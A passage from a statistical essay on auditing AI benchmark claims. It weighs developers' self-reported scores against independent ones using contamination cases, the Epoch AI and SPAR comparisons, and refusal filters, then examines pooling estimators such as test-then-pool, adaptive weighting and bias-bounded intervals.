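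That explanation is plausible even for the mathematics scores. Most of the published percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the test had 41 problems, the fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems. If item and run variances are equal, the difference between two single runs at that pass rate would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a change of 10 is large but not extraordinary. The hallucination scores are harder to judge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the model's technical documentation doesn't even state the number of test items.

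They also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that late changes are normal because the model and its settings are still changing in the days before a launch. The scores could be biased under either explanation, because a developer that corrects problems in its evaluations in good faith will still publish inflated scores if it looks harder for those problems when a result is disappointing.

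### Test items in the training data

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can score well from memory. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes sharp drops in the scores of DeepSeek models and GPT-4o on programming problems that appeared after the models' release or training cutoffs. The paper also warns that results on these problems can be noisy, and that filters for copied text miss paraphrased questions.

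This problem is hard for an auditor to spot. If the auditor and the developer use the same public questions, memorization raises both scores equally, so the scores can match exactly and still be too high. The gap appears only when the auditor uses fresh questions, as in the worked case.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 recent ones, and Astra's score fell to 39%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may be harder and some may not permit a full attack.

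Developers can also train on questions that resemble the test's. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result doesn't carry over to the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses an AI judge.

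Outsiders often can't tell what a developer trained on. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, which stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. An auditor would have had no way to check whether OpenAI kept the promise, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

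### Missing results and other versions of the model

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one company's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The authors argue that companies use benchmarks more as flexible marketing devices than as standard measurements.

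Choosing which scores to publish can introduce bias even if the developer measured every score honestly. If a developer runs many benchmarks, each with a run-to-run standard error of 2 points, and publishes only the scores that beat the model's true pass rate, those scores will be 1.6 points too high on average. Real developers can't select scores this precisely because they don't know the true rates. Companies may also change benchmarks for other reasons, such as dropping one that models have mastered or adding one that suits a new product, so the figures from Baack and colleagues don't show that companies hide bad results.

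Rarely used benchmarks have few independent scores, which is the more immediate difficulty for an auditor. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found third-party evaluations in only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of the 40, developers had copied at least some scores for competing models from other reports. The score a developer lists for a rival's model may therefore be old and produced under a different protocol.

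Sometimes the developer tests a different model from the one it releases. Critics accused Meta of doing this with Llama 4 in 2025, which the company denied. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the scores it gives for Claude Fable on two benchmarks come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

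### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond. For each developer, it chose the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
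| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by its own standard error and tested the result for significance at the 5% level. No gap was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

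The tests were too weak to support that conclusion. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a gap had to exceed about 5 points to be statistically significant. If the gaps were that noisy, each test would have had only a 20% chance of detecting a bias of 3 points.

Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed, which leaves seven self-reported scores. Six of them are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of that average would be

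√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 = 1.0

The 95% interval then runs from −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the data exclude neither zero bias nor a bias of 3 points.

That interval is probably too wide. Epoch AI's standard errors include error from the choice of questions, which should cancel out of the gap because both sides used the same questions. The gaps do vary much less than those standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. An interval based on that standard deviation, allowing for the small sample of seven models, runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points.

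On that calculation, developers' scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, but the calculation can't show whether the developers or Epoch AI caused the difference. If Epoch AI's prompt lowered every model's score by 1 point, all seven gaps would rise by 1 point and the average would look like developer bias. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method can't detect systematic errors in its own testing.

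GPQA Diamond is also a simple test, so a developer has few ways to raise its score through its choice of protocol. Small gaps between developers' and independent scores on it are therefore weak evidence about the gaps on tests of AI agents.

### Larger sets of matched scores

The largest comparison is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from a fellowship program called the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). It compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores, each pair for the same model on the same benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

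An average gap of 5 points would be enough to make pooling harmful in the worked case. But the width of the interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, far more than run noise could produce on most benchmarks. Many pairs of scores must therefore differ in something other than luck, such as the computing budget or the tools, or they may not be proper matches.

Developers' scores were difficult to match with independent ones. SPAR's *Methodology* says a language model was used to identify names that referred to the same model or benchmark. It was also used to compare protocols when the documentation didn't settle whether they matched. This must have happened often, because public databases rarely include developers' settings. An internal review found 27 problems, including arbitrary thresholds for outliers and a tilt towards reasoning models. The page also describes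 a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average bias, which conflicts with the headline figure of 5.0.

The interval is probably too narrow as well, because the pairs cover only 15 benchmarks and scores for the same model or on the same benchmark tend to share errors. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives the same average but a different p-value for the comparison between countries, so the analysis may have changed between versions. The study is reasonable evidence that published scores tend to be high, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to reporting bias.

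Reuel and colleagues counted disagreements regardless of which party reported the higher score. In their database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. Chance alone could produce about that rate, because two single runs of GPQA Diamond would differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time.

But among individual metrics with scores from several organizations, 94 of 181 groups exceeded the same threshold. The two figures count different units, and the threshold doesn't adjust for test size, so neither figure estimates bias. Independent scores are also most often missing on benchmarks for AI agents, where protocols matter most. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on these benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

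Some scores in a developer's table come from outside testers. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 61. The match isn't evidence that OpenAI's own testing is accurate, because both numbers came from Artificial Analysis. Counting such pairs as self-reported would pull the average gap between developers' scores and independent ones towards zero.

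### When the independent score is too low

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how developers' and independent scores can differ widely without any exaggeration by the developer. Automatic filters screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that testers whose questions set off the filters got a refusal if they were using Anthropic's programming interface. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch.

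The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. The combined score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but the score was 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. An auditor who used the second method and compared the result with a developer's score of around 93% would find a gap of nearly 38 points, caused almost entirely by the filters behind the refusals.

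Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered about 8% of the tasks in its index. If its pass rate on those tasks is 20 percentage points lower than the stronger model's, the combined score falls by 1.6 points, which is small enough to miss but larger than the average gap in Epoch AI's comparison. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters affected about 35% of tasks and sometimes switched models partway through a task.

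The right score depends on what the auditor wants to measure. An auditor interested in customers' experience might reasonably count refusals as failures, because a customer whose question is refused doesn't benefit from the model's ability to answer it. An auditor interested in dangerous capabilities would want to test the model without its filters, but outside testers couldn't get that version.

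Most mistakes by an independent tester lower the score, because refusals, server errors, missing tools and short time limits turn possible passes into failures. The average gap between developers' and independent scores therefore probably overstates the bias from developers' selection and undisclosed protocol choices. However, when both sides run the same questions, the gap leaves out any bias from training on those questions.

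## Can the auditor find the biased scores and leave them out?

An auditor can catch a badly biased score, but it will usually miss one that is only just biased enough to make pooling harmful. In the worked case with 1,600 developer tasks, pooling breaks even at a bias of about 2.8 points, which a standard significance test detects only 17% of the time. Statisticians have developed smoother rules that drop biased summaries automatically. These rules work well when the bias is large but poorly when it is close to the sampling error. Reporting the best of several runs tends to produce a bias of about that size.

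### Testing first, then pooling

The obvious procedure is to test whether the discrepancy between the auditor's results and the developer's scores differs significantly from zero, and pool them only if it doesn't. *Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* describes a version from clinical trials called "test-then-pool", in which researchers compare their own control group with historical patients before combining the two.

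In the worked case, the auditor's 400 tasks contribute 6.25 squared points to the variance of the discrepancy and the developer's 1,600 tasks contribute 1.56, so the standard error is √7.81, or 2.8 points. A test at the 5% level rejects the reported score if the discrepancy exceeds 1.96 × 2.8 = 5.5 points in either direction.

Pooling with the efficient weight ξ lowers the variance by ξ² times the variance of the discrepancy, while a bias of h adds ξ²h² to the mean squared error. The break-even bias is therefore always one standard error of the discrepancy, whatever the correlation and the sizes of the two tests. This makes the chance that a 5% test detects it the same in every audit:

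Φ(1 − 1.96) + Φ(−1 − 1.96) = 0.1685 + 0.0015 = 0.17

If the auditor tests only for scores that are too high, the chance of catching the break-even bias rises to 26%. Rejecting any score with a discrepancy above one standard error would catch it 52% of the time, but would also throw out 32% of unbiased scores.

More auditor data would improve the test only to a limit, because the reported score has its own standard error of 1.25 points. Even if the auditor ran unlimited tasks under the developer's protocol and so knew β exactly, the test would have only 61% power to detect a bias of 2.8 points, which is 2.24 standard errors. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power, which the test would reach only for biases above 3.5 points.

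Rerunning the developer's tasks is a more sensitive test for bias, because the error from the choice of tasks cancels. In the worked case, running all 1,600 tasks once would detect a 2.8-point bias at least 94% of the time. This doesn't hold if the bias came from training on those tasks. But an auditor that can do 1,600 more runs doesn't need the developer's score. If it used those runs on fresh tasks under its own protocol, its standard error would fall to 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 from pooling.

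To see what testing does to the final estimate, it helps to think of each rule as a way of estimating h. The auditor subtracts its estimate of h from the reported score and then pools as usual. Pooling without a test amounts to estimating h as zero, and ignoring the reported score amounts to estimating h as the whole gap between the two scores. In the worked case,

mean squared error = 3.05 + 0.64² × (mean squared error of the estimate of h)

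where 3.05 is the variance of efficient pooling with an unbiased score and 0.64 is its weight on the discrepancy. The table applies this formula to biases of zero to four standard errors. For comparison, the auditor's own results alone have a typical error of 2.5 points.

| Bias (points) | Chance the test rejects the score | Typical error, always pooling | Typical error, test-then-pool | Coverage, test-then-pool |
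|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 94% |
| 2.8 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 83% |
| 5.6 | 52% | 4.0 | 3.3 | 72% |
| 8.4 | 85% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 11.2 | 98% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 94% |

Testing reported scores for bias before pooling them limits the damage from large biases, but it loses some of the gain from pooling when a score is unbiased. It improves on the auditor's own results only if the bias is below about 2.3 points. The interval's coverage is worst at intermediate biases, where the auditor often pools a biased score and then reports the usual interval as if it had always planned to pool.

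### Reducing the weight gradually

Test-then-pool also has an awkward jump. With a discrepancy just under 5.5 points, the auditor adjusts its estimate by 3.5 points, and with one just over 5.5, it makes no adjustment at all. Hu and colleagues avoid the jump with an adaptive estimator, which multiplies the efficient weight by

max{0, 1 − λ|discrepancy|^α}

The factor is 1 when the auditor and the developer agree exactly. It falls as they diverge and is zero once the discrepancy reaches λ^(−1/α). Each reported score has its own factor. The formula also shrinks each score's correlations with the others, so a score with a factor of zero no longer affects the weights on the rest.

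Hu and colleagues set α to 4 and λ to c√n, and choose c from a list of values between 1/5 and 5 by cross-validation:

1. Split the auditor's data into three parts.
2. For each value of c, compute the adaptive estimate from two of the parts and the reported score, and compare it with the plain estimate from the third part.
3. Repeat this with each part held out in turn, and keep the value of c with the smallest average squared difference.

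Suppose this gives a cut-off of 8.4 points in the worked case, which is three standard errors of the discrepancy. The auditor would then adjust its estimate as follows.

| Discrepancy (points) | Share of the efficient weight kept | Adjustment (points) | Adjustment under test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 87% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 74% | 2.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 51% | 2.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

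The adaptive estimator is smoother, but it is no safer in the worst case. With this cut-off, its typical error is largest, at about 3.5 points, when the bias is around 7 points.

Cross-validation is unlikely to help much in an audit of this size. Each held-out part has only about 133 tasks, so its pass rate has a standard error of 4.3 points. That error is too large to show reliably whether a 2-point adjustment was an improvement.

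The effect of the published settings also depends on the units of the scores. With 400 tasks and scores written as fractions, such as 0.51, values of c from 1/5 to 5 put the cut-off between 71 and 32 percentage points, so the estimator would accept almost any score. With the same scores written as percentages, the cut-off would be between 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points, and the estimator would reject almost all of them. An auditor should first rescale the discrepancy so that the possible cut-offs equal a few standard errors, as they did in Hu and colleagues' simulations, where typical standard errors were about 0.1 and the cut-offs ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

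The units do matter in Hu and colleagues' *Helicobacter pylori* example, where the discrepancy was 0.023. They interpret the identical adaptive and efficient estimates as a sign that the outside average was transportable. But with 362 patients and outcomes scored 0 or 1, no value of c on their list would have changed the weight by more than 0.003%. Even a 10-percentage-point discrepancy would have changed it by only about 1%.

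### The oracle property

Statisticians call an estimator an "oracle" if it could be built only by someone who knew in advance which summaries were unbiased and used only those. Hu and colleagues prove that in large samples their adaptive estimator has the same distribution as the oracle, provided that λ grows with n but more slowly than n^(α/2).

The proof compares how fast the discrepancy shrinks with how fast λ grows. If a score is unbiased, the discrepancy is only sampling error and shrinks like 1/√n. With the paper's settings, λ grows like √n, so λ|discrepancy|⁴ shrinks like √n/n². The factor then approaches 1, and the auditor uses the score in full. If the score is biased, the discrepancy settles at the size of the bias while λ keeps growing, so the factor eventually reaches zero.

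The second half of this argument depends on the bias staying fixed as the samples grow, so that even a small bias eventually becomes much larger than the sampling error. But a real auditor has one sample of one size, and the bias may be no larger than the sampling error. To study that situation, Hu and colleagues also consider a bias that shrinks at the same 1/√n rate as the sampling error. The factor then approaches 1 even though the score is biased, and the estimator has as much bias as it would if the auditor had never checked.

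### Simulations with biased summaries

Hu and colleagues tested the adaptive estimator on a regression with two correlated predictors, using 500 observations in the main study and 2,000 in the outside study. The outside study reported two coefficients, one from a regression on each predictor alone. That study measured the second predictor with random error, which biases its coefficient towards zero.

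In the first version, measurement error halved the second reported coefficient. Efficient pooling then had a typical error of 0.83 for the second predictor's effect, compared with 0.11 for the main study alone, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 simulations. Its intervals for the first predictor's effect also missed the true value every time, although the summary for that predictor was unbiased. The earlier method from Zhang, Deng and colleagues, which also assumes transportability, did no better.

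The adaptive estimator had about 95% coverage for both effects. It also kept most of the benefit of the unbiased summary, with a typical error of 0.084 for the first effect, compared with 0.083 for the oracle and 0.111 for the main study alone. When both summaries were unbiased, it was only slightly less accurate than efficient pooling for the second effect, with a typical error of 0.070 compared with 0.067.

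A second set of simulations varied the amount of measurement error. The table gives typical errors for the second effect, multiplied by 100, with coverage in brackets. The column headings show how much the measurement error reduced the reported coefficient.

| Method | Reduced by 0.2% | Reduced by 4% | Reduced by 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study alone | 11.3 (94.9%) | 11.3 (94.9%) | 11.3 (94.9%) |
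| Efficient pooling | 6.6 (94.5%) | 9.4 (84.7%) | 77.9 (0%) |
| Adaptive estimator | 6.8 (95.1%) | 9.4 (86.9%) | 11.3 (94.5%) |

In the middle column, the adaptive estimator was almost the same as efficient pooling because it barely adjusted for the bias. Its typical error was still lower than the main study's, so it was a good choice for someone who wanted only a single best number. But its confidence intervals missed the truth 13% of the time instead of 5%. For an auditor who has to say whether a model is below some capability threshold, those misses matter more than a slightly better estimate.

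### Repairing the intervals

To restore coverage, Hu and colleagues propose a "re-bootstrap". The difficulty is that the right width for the interval depends on h, which the auditor can estimate only from the noisy discrepancy. Their procedure therefore tries several values:

1. Draw a number of candidate values for h (10 in the main simulations) from a normal distribution centered on the observed gap, with the discrepancy's standard error.
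2. Shrink the candidates towards zero, because values drawn this way tend to be too large.
3. For each candidate, simulate 500 pairs of an auditor's estimate and a discrepancy, apply the adaptive estimator to each pair, and record how far off it is.
4. Build the interval from the most pessimistic of these results.

If the discrepancy is extremely significant, the procedure skips the first two steps and uses the observed gap as h. The table gives average interval widths for the second effect, again multiplied by 100.

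| Method | Reduced by 0.2% | Reduced by 4% | Reduced by 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study alone | 43.9 (95.4%) | 43.9 (95.4%) | 43.9 (95.4%) |
| Adaptive estimator | 27.0 (95.8%) | 27.5 (85.6%) | 43.7 (95.3%) |
| Re-bootstrap | 35.2 (97.0%) | 37.6 (93.5%) | 50.6 (97.9%) |

At moderate bias, the re-bootstrap brought coverage close to 95%, with intervals 14% narrower than those from the main study alone. At large bias, its intervals were 15% wider than those from the main study alone, about as much as they would widen if a quarter of the main data were discarded.

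The benefit at moderate bias is also easily lost. With 10 candidates, coverage fell from 94.1% to 92.2% as the main study grew from 500 to 2,000 observations. With 50 candidates, coverage stayed near 95%, but the average interval width at 500 observations rose to 42.1, only 4% narrower than the main study's interval. About 9% more data would narrow the interval by the same amount.

The shrinking step has another weakness. When the discrepancy is smaller than its standard error, the step multiplies every candidate by zero, so the procedure simulates only an unbiased score. At the break-even bias, this would happen 48% of the time.

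It also happened in the *Helicobacter pylori* example, where the discrepancy was 0.023, with a standard error of about 0.054. The re-bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.074, compared with 0.055 from the adaptive estimator. Hu and colleagues conclude that the result is robust to moderate differences between the hospitals, but by their published formula, the procedure never tried a nonzero difference. The higher p-value probably reflects simulation noise in the most pessimistic of several results.

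### Why best-of-several reporting is hard to catch

In the earlier GPQA Diamond example, the pass rate is 80% and the best of five runs is on average 2.3 points too high. An auditor that reruns the same questions once, and assumes the developer also ran them once, would reject the score only if the discrepancy exceeded 5.6 points. The table gives the approximate chance of rejection. The last column is for an auditor that reruns the questions enough times to know the model's true average.

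| Developer's runs | Average bias (points) | Chance of detection, one auditor run | Chance of detection, unlimited auditor runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 14% | 22% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 21% | 40% |

The last column gives the probability that the best of k honest runs exceeds the upper limit of the 5% test. A single honest run has a 97.5% chance of falling below that limit, so the probability is 1 − 0.975ᵏ. The developer's runs are all genuine, so the best one usually looks like an ordinary, slightly lucky run.

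A larger benchmark wouldn't make the bias easier to detect. As the number of questions grows, the bias and the standard error of the discrepancy shrink at the same rate, so the bias stays the same number of standard errors from zero. The oracle property doesn't cover this case.

Detecting the bias is even harder if the two sides use separate questions. Suppose both sides run the same number of questions, and item and run variances are equal. If the developer reports the best of ten runs, its score is biased by 1.54/2 = 0.77 standard errors of the discrepancy, whatever the size of the tests. That is below the break-even point, so pooling would still reduce the auditor's typical error. But the bias always favors the developer, so it won't average out over many audits, and the auditor's intervals will be too narrow each time.

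This bias can grow if a developer also picks the luckiest of several model versions or reruns only its disappointing results. The bias could then exceed the break-even point without producing a suspicious-looking discrepancy.

### What a developer could do if it knew the rule

Auditors normally publish their methods, so a developer could work out how biased a score can be before the auditor's rule excludes it. The developer could then rerun the test until it got a score as high as it wanted, without having to invent one.

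In the worked case, the auditor's 5% test limits how much the developer can gain by exaggerating its score. A bias of 1.4 points would raise the auditor's estimate by 0.6 points on average, and the test would reject the score 8% of the time, only slightly more often than the 5% for an unbiased score. A bias of 2.8 points would raise the estimate by 1.0 point on average. The largest average gain is about 1.2 points, from a bias of 4.2 points. A larger bias would raise the estimate by less on average because the test would reject the score more often.

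The developer could gain much more if it saw the auditor's results before publishing its own. It could then report a score 5.4 points above the auditor's result for the same protocol, and the auditor would accept it and raise its estimate by 3.5 points every time. With the adaptive estimator and a cut-off of 8.4 points, the most the developer could gain is 2.9 points. Both gains are larger than the auditor's standard error of 2.5 points, so an auditor should accept only scores that the developer published before seeing any of the auditor's results.

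Rejecting exaggerated scores may also do little to discourage them, because the developer loses nothing if the auditor then relies on its own results. A developer would have more reason to be careful if the auditor published every discrepancy, including those that are not statistically significant on their own. A consistent bias of one standard error in each of 20 similar, independent audits would put the average discrepancy about 4.5 of its own standard errors from zero, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

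### Other rules and their limits

*Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* proposes a different rule for a researcher who wants the average outcome in one population and has only averages from another. The two populations may differ in their mix of people, as long as similar people have the same expected outcome in both. The method reweights the researcher's own data to match the outside averages. It keeps the combined estimate only if its estimated mean squared error is no larger than that of the average from the researcher's data alone.

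The rule treats the bias as zero unless the combined estimate and the researcher's own average differ by more than √(log n) standard errors of their difference. In the worked case, applying this rule to the efficient pooled estimate would be a significance test at the 1.4% level, with a critical value of √(log 400) = 2.45. The test would detect the break-even bias only 7% of the time.

In simulations with 200 observations in the main sample and 2,000 in the outside data, the paper's preferred version of the method reduced mean squared error by 6% to 52%. It did much worse in a test where both of the method's models were wrong, because the outside data then introduced a fixed bias.

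| Observations in the main sample | How often the rule used the outside data | Mean squared error relative to the main sample alone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30.9% | 1.86 |
| 500 | 4.4% | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

With 200 observations, the rule rejected the biased data more than two thirds of the time but still nearly doubled the mean squared error. According to the paper, no rule based on the data can consistently distinguish a bias of order 1/√n from sampling error.

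In the worked case, suppose a reported score is equally likely to have a bias of zero or 2.8 points. The discrepancy between that score and the auditor's own result then follows one of two bell curves whose centers are only one standard error apart, so even the best possible rule for deciding whether the score is biased would be wrong 31% of the time. The auditor's other results don't help, because they contain no information about how the developer ran its test.

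In a series of papers in the 2000s, the statisticians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher studied what happens when researchers use the same data to choose a model and then to estimate something with it. They showed that the distribution of the final estimate can depend so sharply on unknown quantities that no method can estimate that distribution reliably in all cases. They also showed that the worst-case error of estimators with an oracle property grows without limit, relative to the ordinary sampling error, as the sample gets larger. They compared these estimators to Hodges' estimator, which favors one particular value. In the auditor's case, that value would be a bias of zero.

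The adaptive estimator's cut-off, for example, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many tasks. Suppose both sides in the worked case ran 256 times as many and c stayed the same. The auditor's own standard error would fall from 2.5 points to 0.16, but the cut-off would fall only from 8.4 points to 4.2. A bias of 2.8 points would then be easy to detect, at 16 standard errors from zero, but the estimator would still keep 80% of the weight and be off by 1.4 points, about nine times the standard error of the auditor's own results.

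*Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) examines how well a researcher can do with a small unbiased trial and a large study that may be biased. It judges each method by its worst performance over all biases up to some limit. A researcher who knows the limit can get the best possible rate of error by pooling the data if the limit is below the trial's standard error, and using the trial alone otherwise.

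If the researcher doesn't know the limit, a method that Chen and colleagues call anchored thresholding does nearly as well. It estimates the bias as the observed gap minus a margin of λ standard errors, or as zero if the gap is smaller than the margin. It then corrects the larger study by that amount before pooling. They prove that the method's squared error is within a factor of about log n of the best possible rate.

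That factor matters in an ordinary audit. With λ = √(log 400), the margin in the worked case would be 2.45 × 2.8 = 6.8 points. Test-then-pool would ignore a developer's score that was 30 points too high, but this method would correct all but 6.8 points of the error, and the remainder would raise the auditor's estimate by 0.64 × 6.8 = 4.4 points.

Confidence intervals are harder to get right than point estimates. Chen and colleagues prove that if an interval has to be valid for every bias up to some limit, it must generally be long enough to allow for that limit, even when the actual bias is zero. Suppose the developer's score measures the auditor's target itself and is based on 40,000 tasks. With an unbiased score, pooling would shrink the auditor's 95% interval from ±4.9 points to about ±0.5. But if the auditor can't rule out a bias as large as its own standard error, no valid interval can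 shrink as much as the size of the developer's test would otherwise allow.

The theorem allows improvement by a constant factor, so it doesn't rule out modest gains like those of the re-bootstrap. To get more than that, the auditor needs a reason from outside the data to believe the bias is small.

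## Can the auditor pool safely by assuming a limit on the bias?

An auditor can pool safely if it can defend a limit on the reporting bias, but allowing for that much bias removes much of the gain in accuracy. In the worked case with 1,600 developer tasks, an auditor that allows for a bias of up to 3 points has a typical error of at most 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 points if it uses only its own results and 1.7 points if it pools an unbiased score. The auditor can argue for a limit directly, infer the likely size of the bias from past reports, or model how the developer chooses which scores to publish.

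### A limit on the size of the bias

Suppose the auditor assumes that |h| is at most b. It still pools as Hu and colleagues do, by subtracting ξ times the discrepancy from its own estimate, so a reporting bias of h shifts the result by ξh. The mean squared error, multiplied by n, is then

E(φ²) − 2ξc + ξ²(v + n·h²)

where c is the covariance of the two influence functions and v is n times the variance of the discrepancy. The worst case is a bias of exactly b in either direction. Setting h to b and the derivative with respect to ξ to zero gives the safest weight:

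ξ = c/(v + n·b²)

In the worked case, c is 0.20 and v is 0.3125. With b = 0.03, n·b² is 0.36, so the weight is 0.20/(0.3125 + 0.36) = 0.30, less than half the 0.64 that an unbiased score would get.

The limit enters the formula in the same place as the developer's sampling error, so it acts like extra variance. A score from 1,600 tasks with a possible bias of 3 points gets the same weight as an unbiased score from 237 tasks. Running more tasks doesn't reduce the bias, so even a score from unlimited tasks would get only the weight of an unbiased score from 278 tasks.

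The table uses the earlier example, in which the auditor measures 50.5% under its own protocol and 48% under the developer's, and the developer reports 51%.

| Limit b (points) | Weight | Worst-case typical error (points) | Unbiased tasks the report is worth | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 1,600 | 52.4% | 49.0–55.8% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 976 | 52.2% | 48.6–55.8% |
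| 2 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 449 | 51.8% | 47.8–55.7% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 237 | 51.4% | 47.1–55.7% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 94 | 51.0% | 46.4–55.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 50.5% | 45.6–55.4% |

*Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2018) gives the method for these intervals. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes no bias. If the bias could be as large as t standard errors, the auditor replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier c, chosen so that a normal variable with mean t and standard deviation 1 falls between −c and c 95% of the time. With b = 3, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 1.99 points and a bias of at most 0.89 points (about 0.30 × 3), so t is 0.45. The multiplier rises to 2.14 and the half-width is 4.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the auditor's own results.

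A cruder method would add the full 0.89 points to both ends of an ordinary interval, giving a half-width of 4.8 points. This is wider than necessary because the estimate can't be too high and too low at once. An auditor who used the correct multiplier but kept the weight of 0.64 would also get a half-width of 4.8 points. Armstrong and Kolesár stress this second mistake of not adjusting the weight for bias. In their model of demand for cars, adjusting the weights shortened the intervals, in some cases by a factor of three or more.

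### Choosing the limit

The auditor's data can show that a limit is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the worked case, a discrepancy of 10 points would rule out any limit below about 5.4 points at the 95% level (10 − 1.645 × 2.8). A discrepancy of zero would not rule out any limit, because an unlucky draw of tasks could have hidden a bias.

The theorem from Chen and colleagues did not rule out somewhat shorter intervals when the discrepancy looks small. Armstrong and Kolesár show that the possible gain is small, because any 95% interval that is valid for every bias up to the limit must be at least 72% as long as theirs on average. They advise researchers to plot the interval against the limit, or to report the limit at which a conclusion fails. In the example, the auditor's own results don't establish that the pass rate exceeds 48%, but the pooled results do, as long as the bias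 is no more than about 1.7 points. A reader who thinks the bias could be larger can disregard the conclusion.

A limit is easy to defend for some causes of bias. If luck on each attempt contributes a variance of 0.05 per task, the run-to-run standard error over 1,600 tasks is 0.56 points, and the best of 100 runs would be about 1.4 points too high on average. An auditor who knows the developer's protocol and worries only about reruns could reasonably use a limit of 1.5 points. Undisclosed protocol differences have no such limit: on ARC-AGI-3, there was a 37-point gap between two harnesses.

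Knowing the direction of the bias also helps. If the auditor is sure that h lies between 0 and 3 points, it can subtract 1.5 from the reported score and use a limit of 1.5. The worst-case typical error then falls from 2.2 to 1.9 points, and the half-width from 4.3 to 3.8. But the direction isn't always obvious. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but they may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

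*Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) replaces the explicit limit with an assumption that the biased estimator's mean squared error is no larger than the unbiased one's. In the worked case with the ordinary weight of 0.64, this gives a half-width of 4.7 points, slightly narrower than 4.9. The auditor still has to judge how large the bias could be, because assuming that pooling doesn't increase the mean squared error is the same as assuming that the bias is below the break-even 2.8 points.

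### When the true bias exceeds the limit

A slightly optimistic limit does little damage. Setting the pooled mean squared error equal to the auditor's own variance gives a break-even bias of

√(variance of the discrepancy + 2b²)

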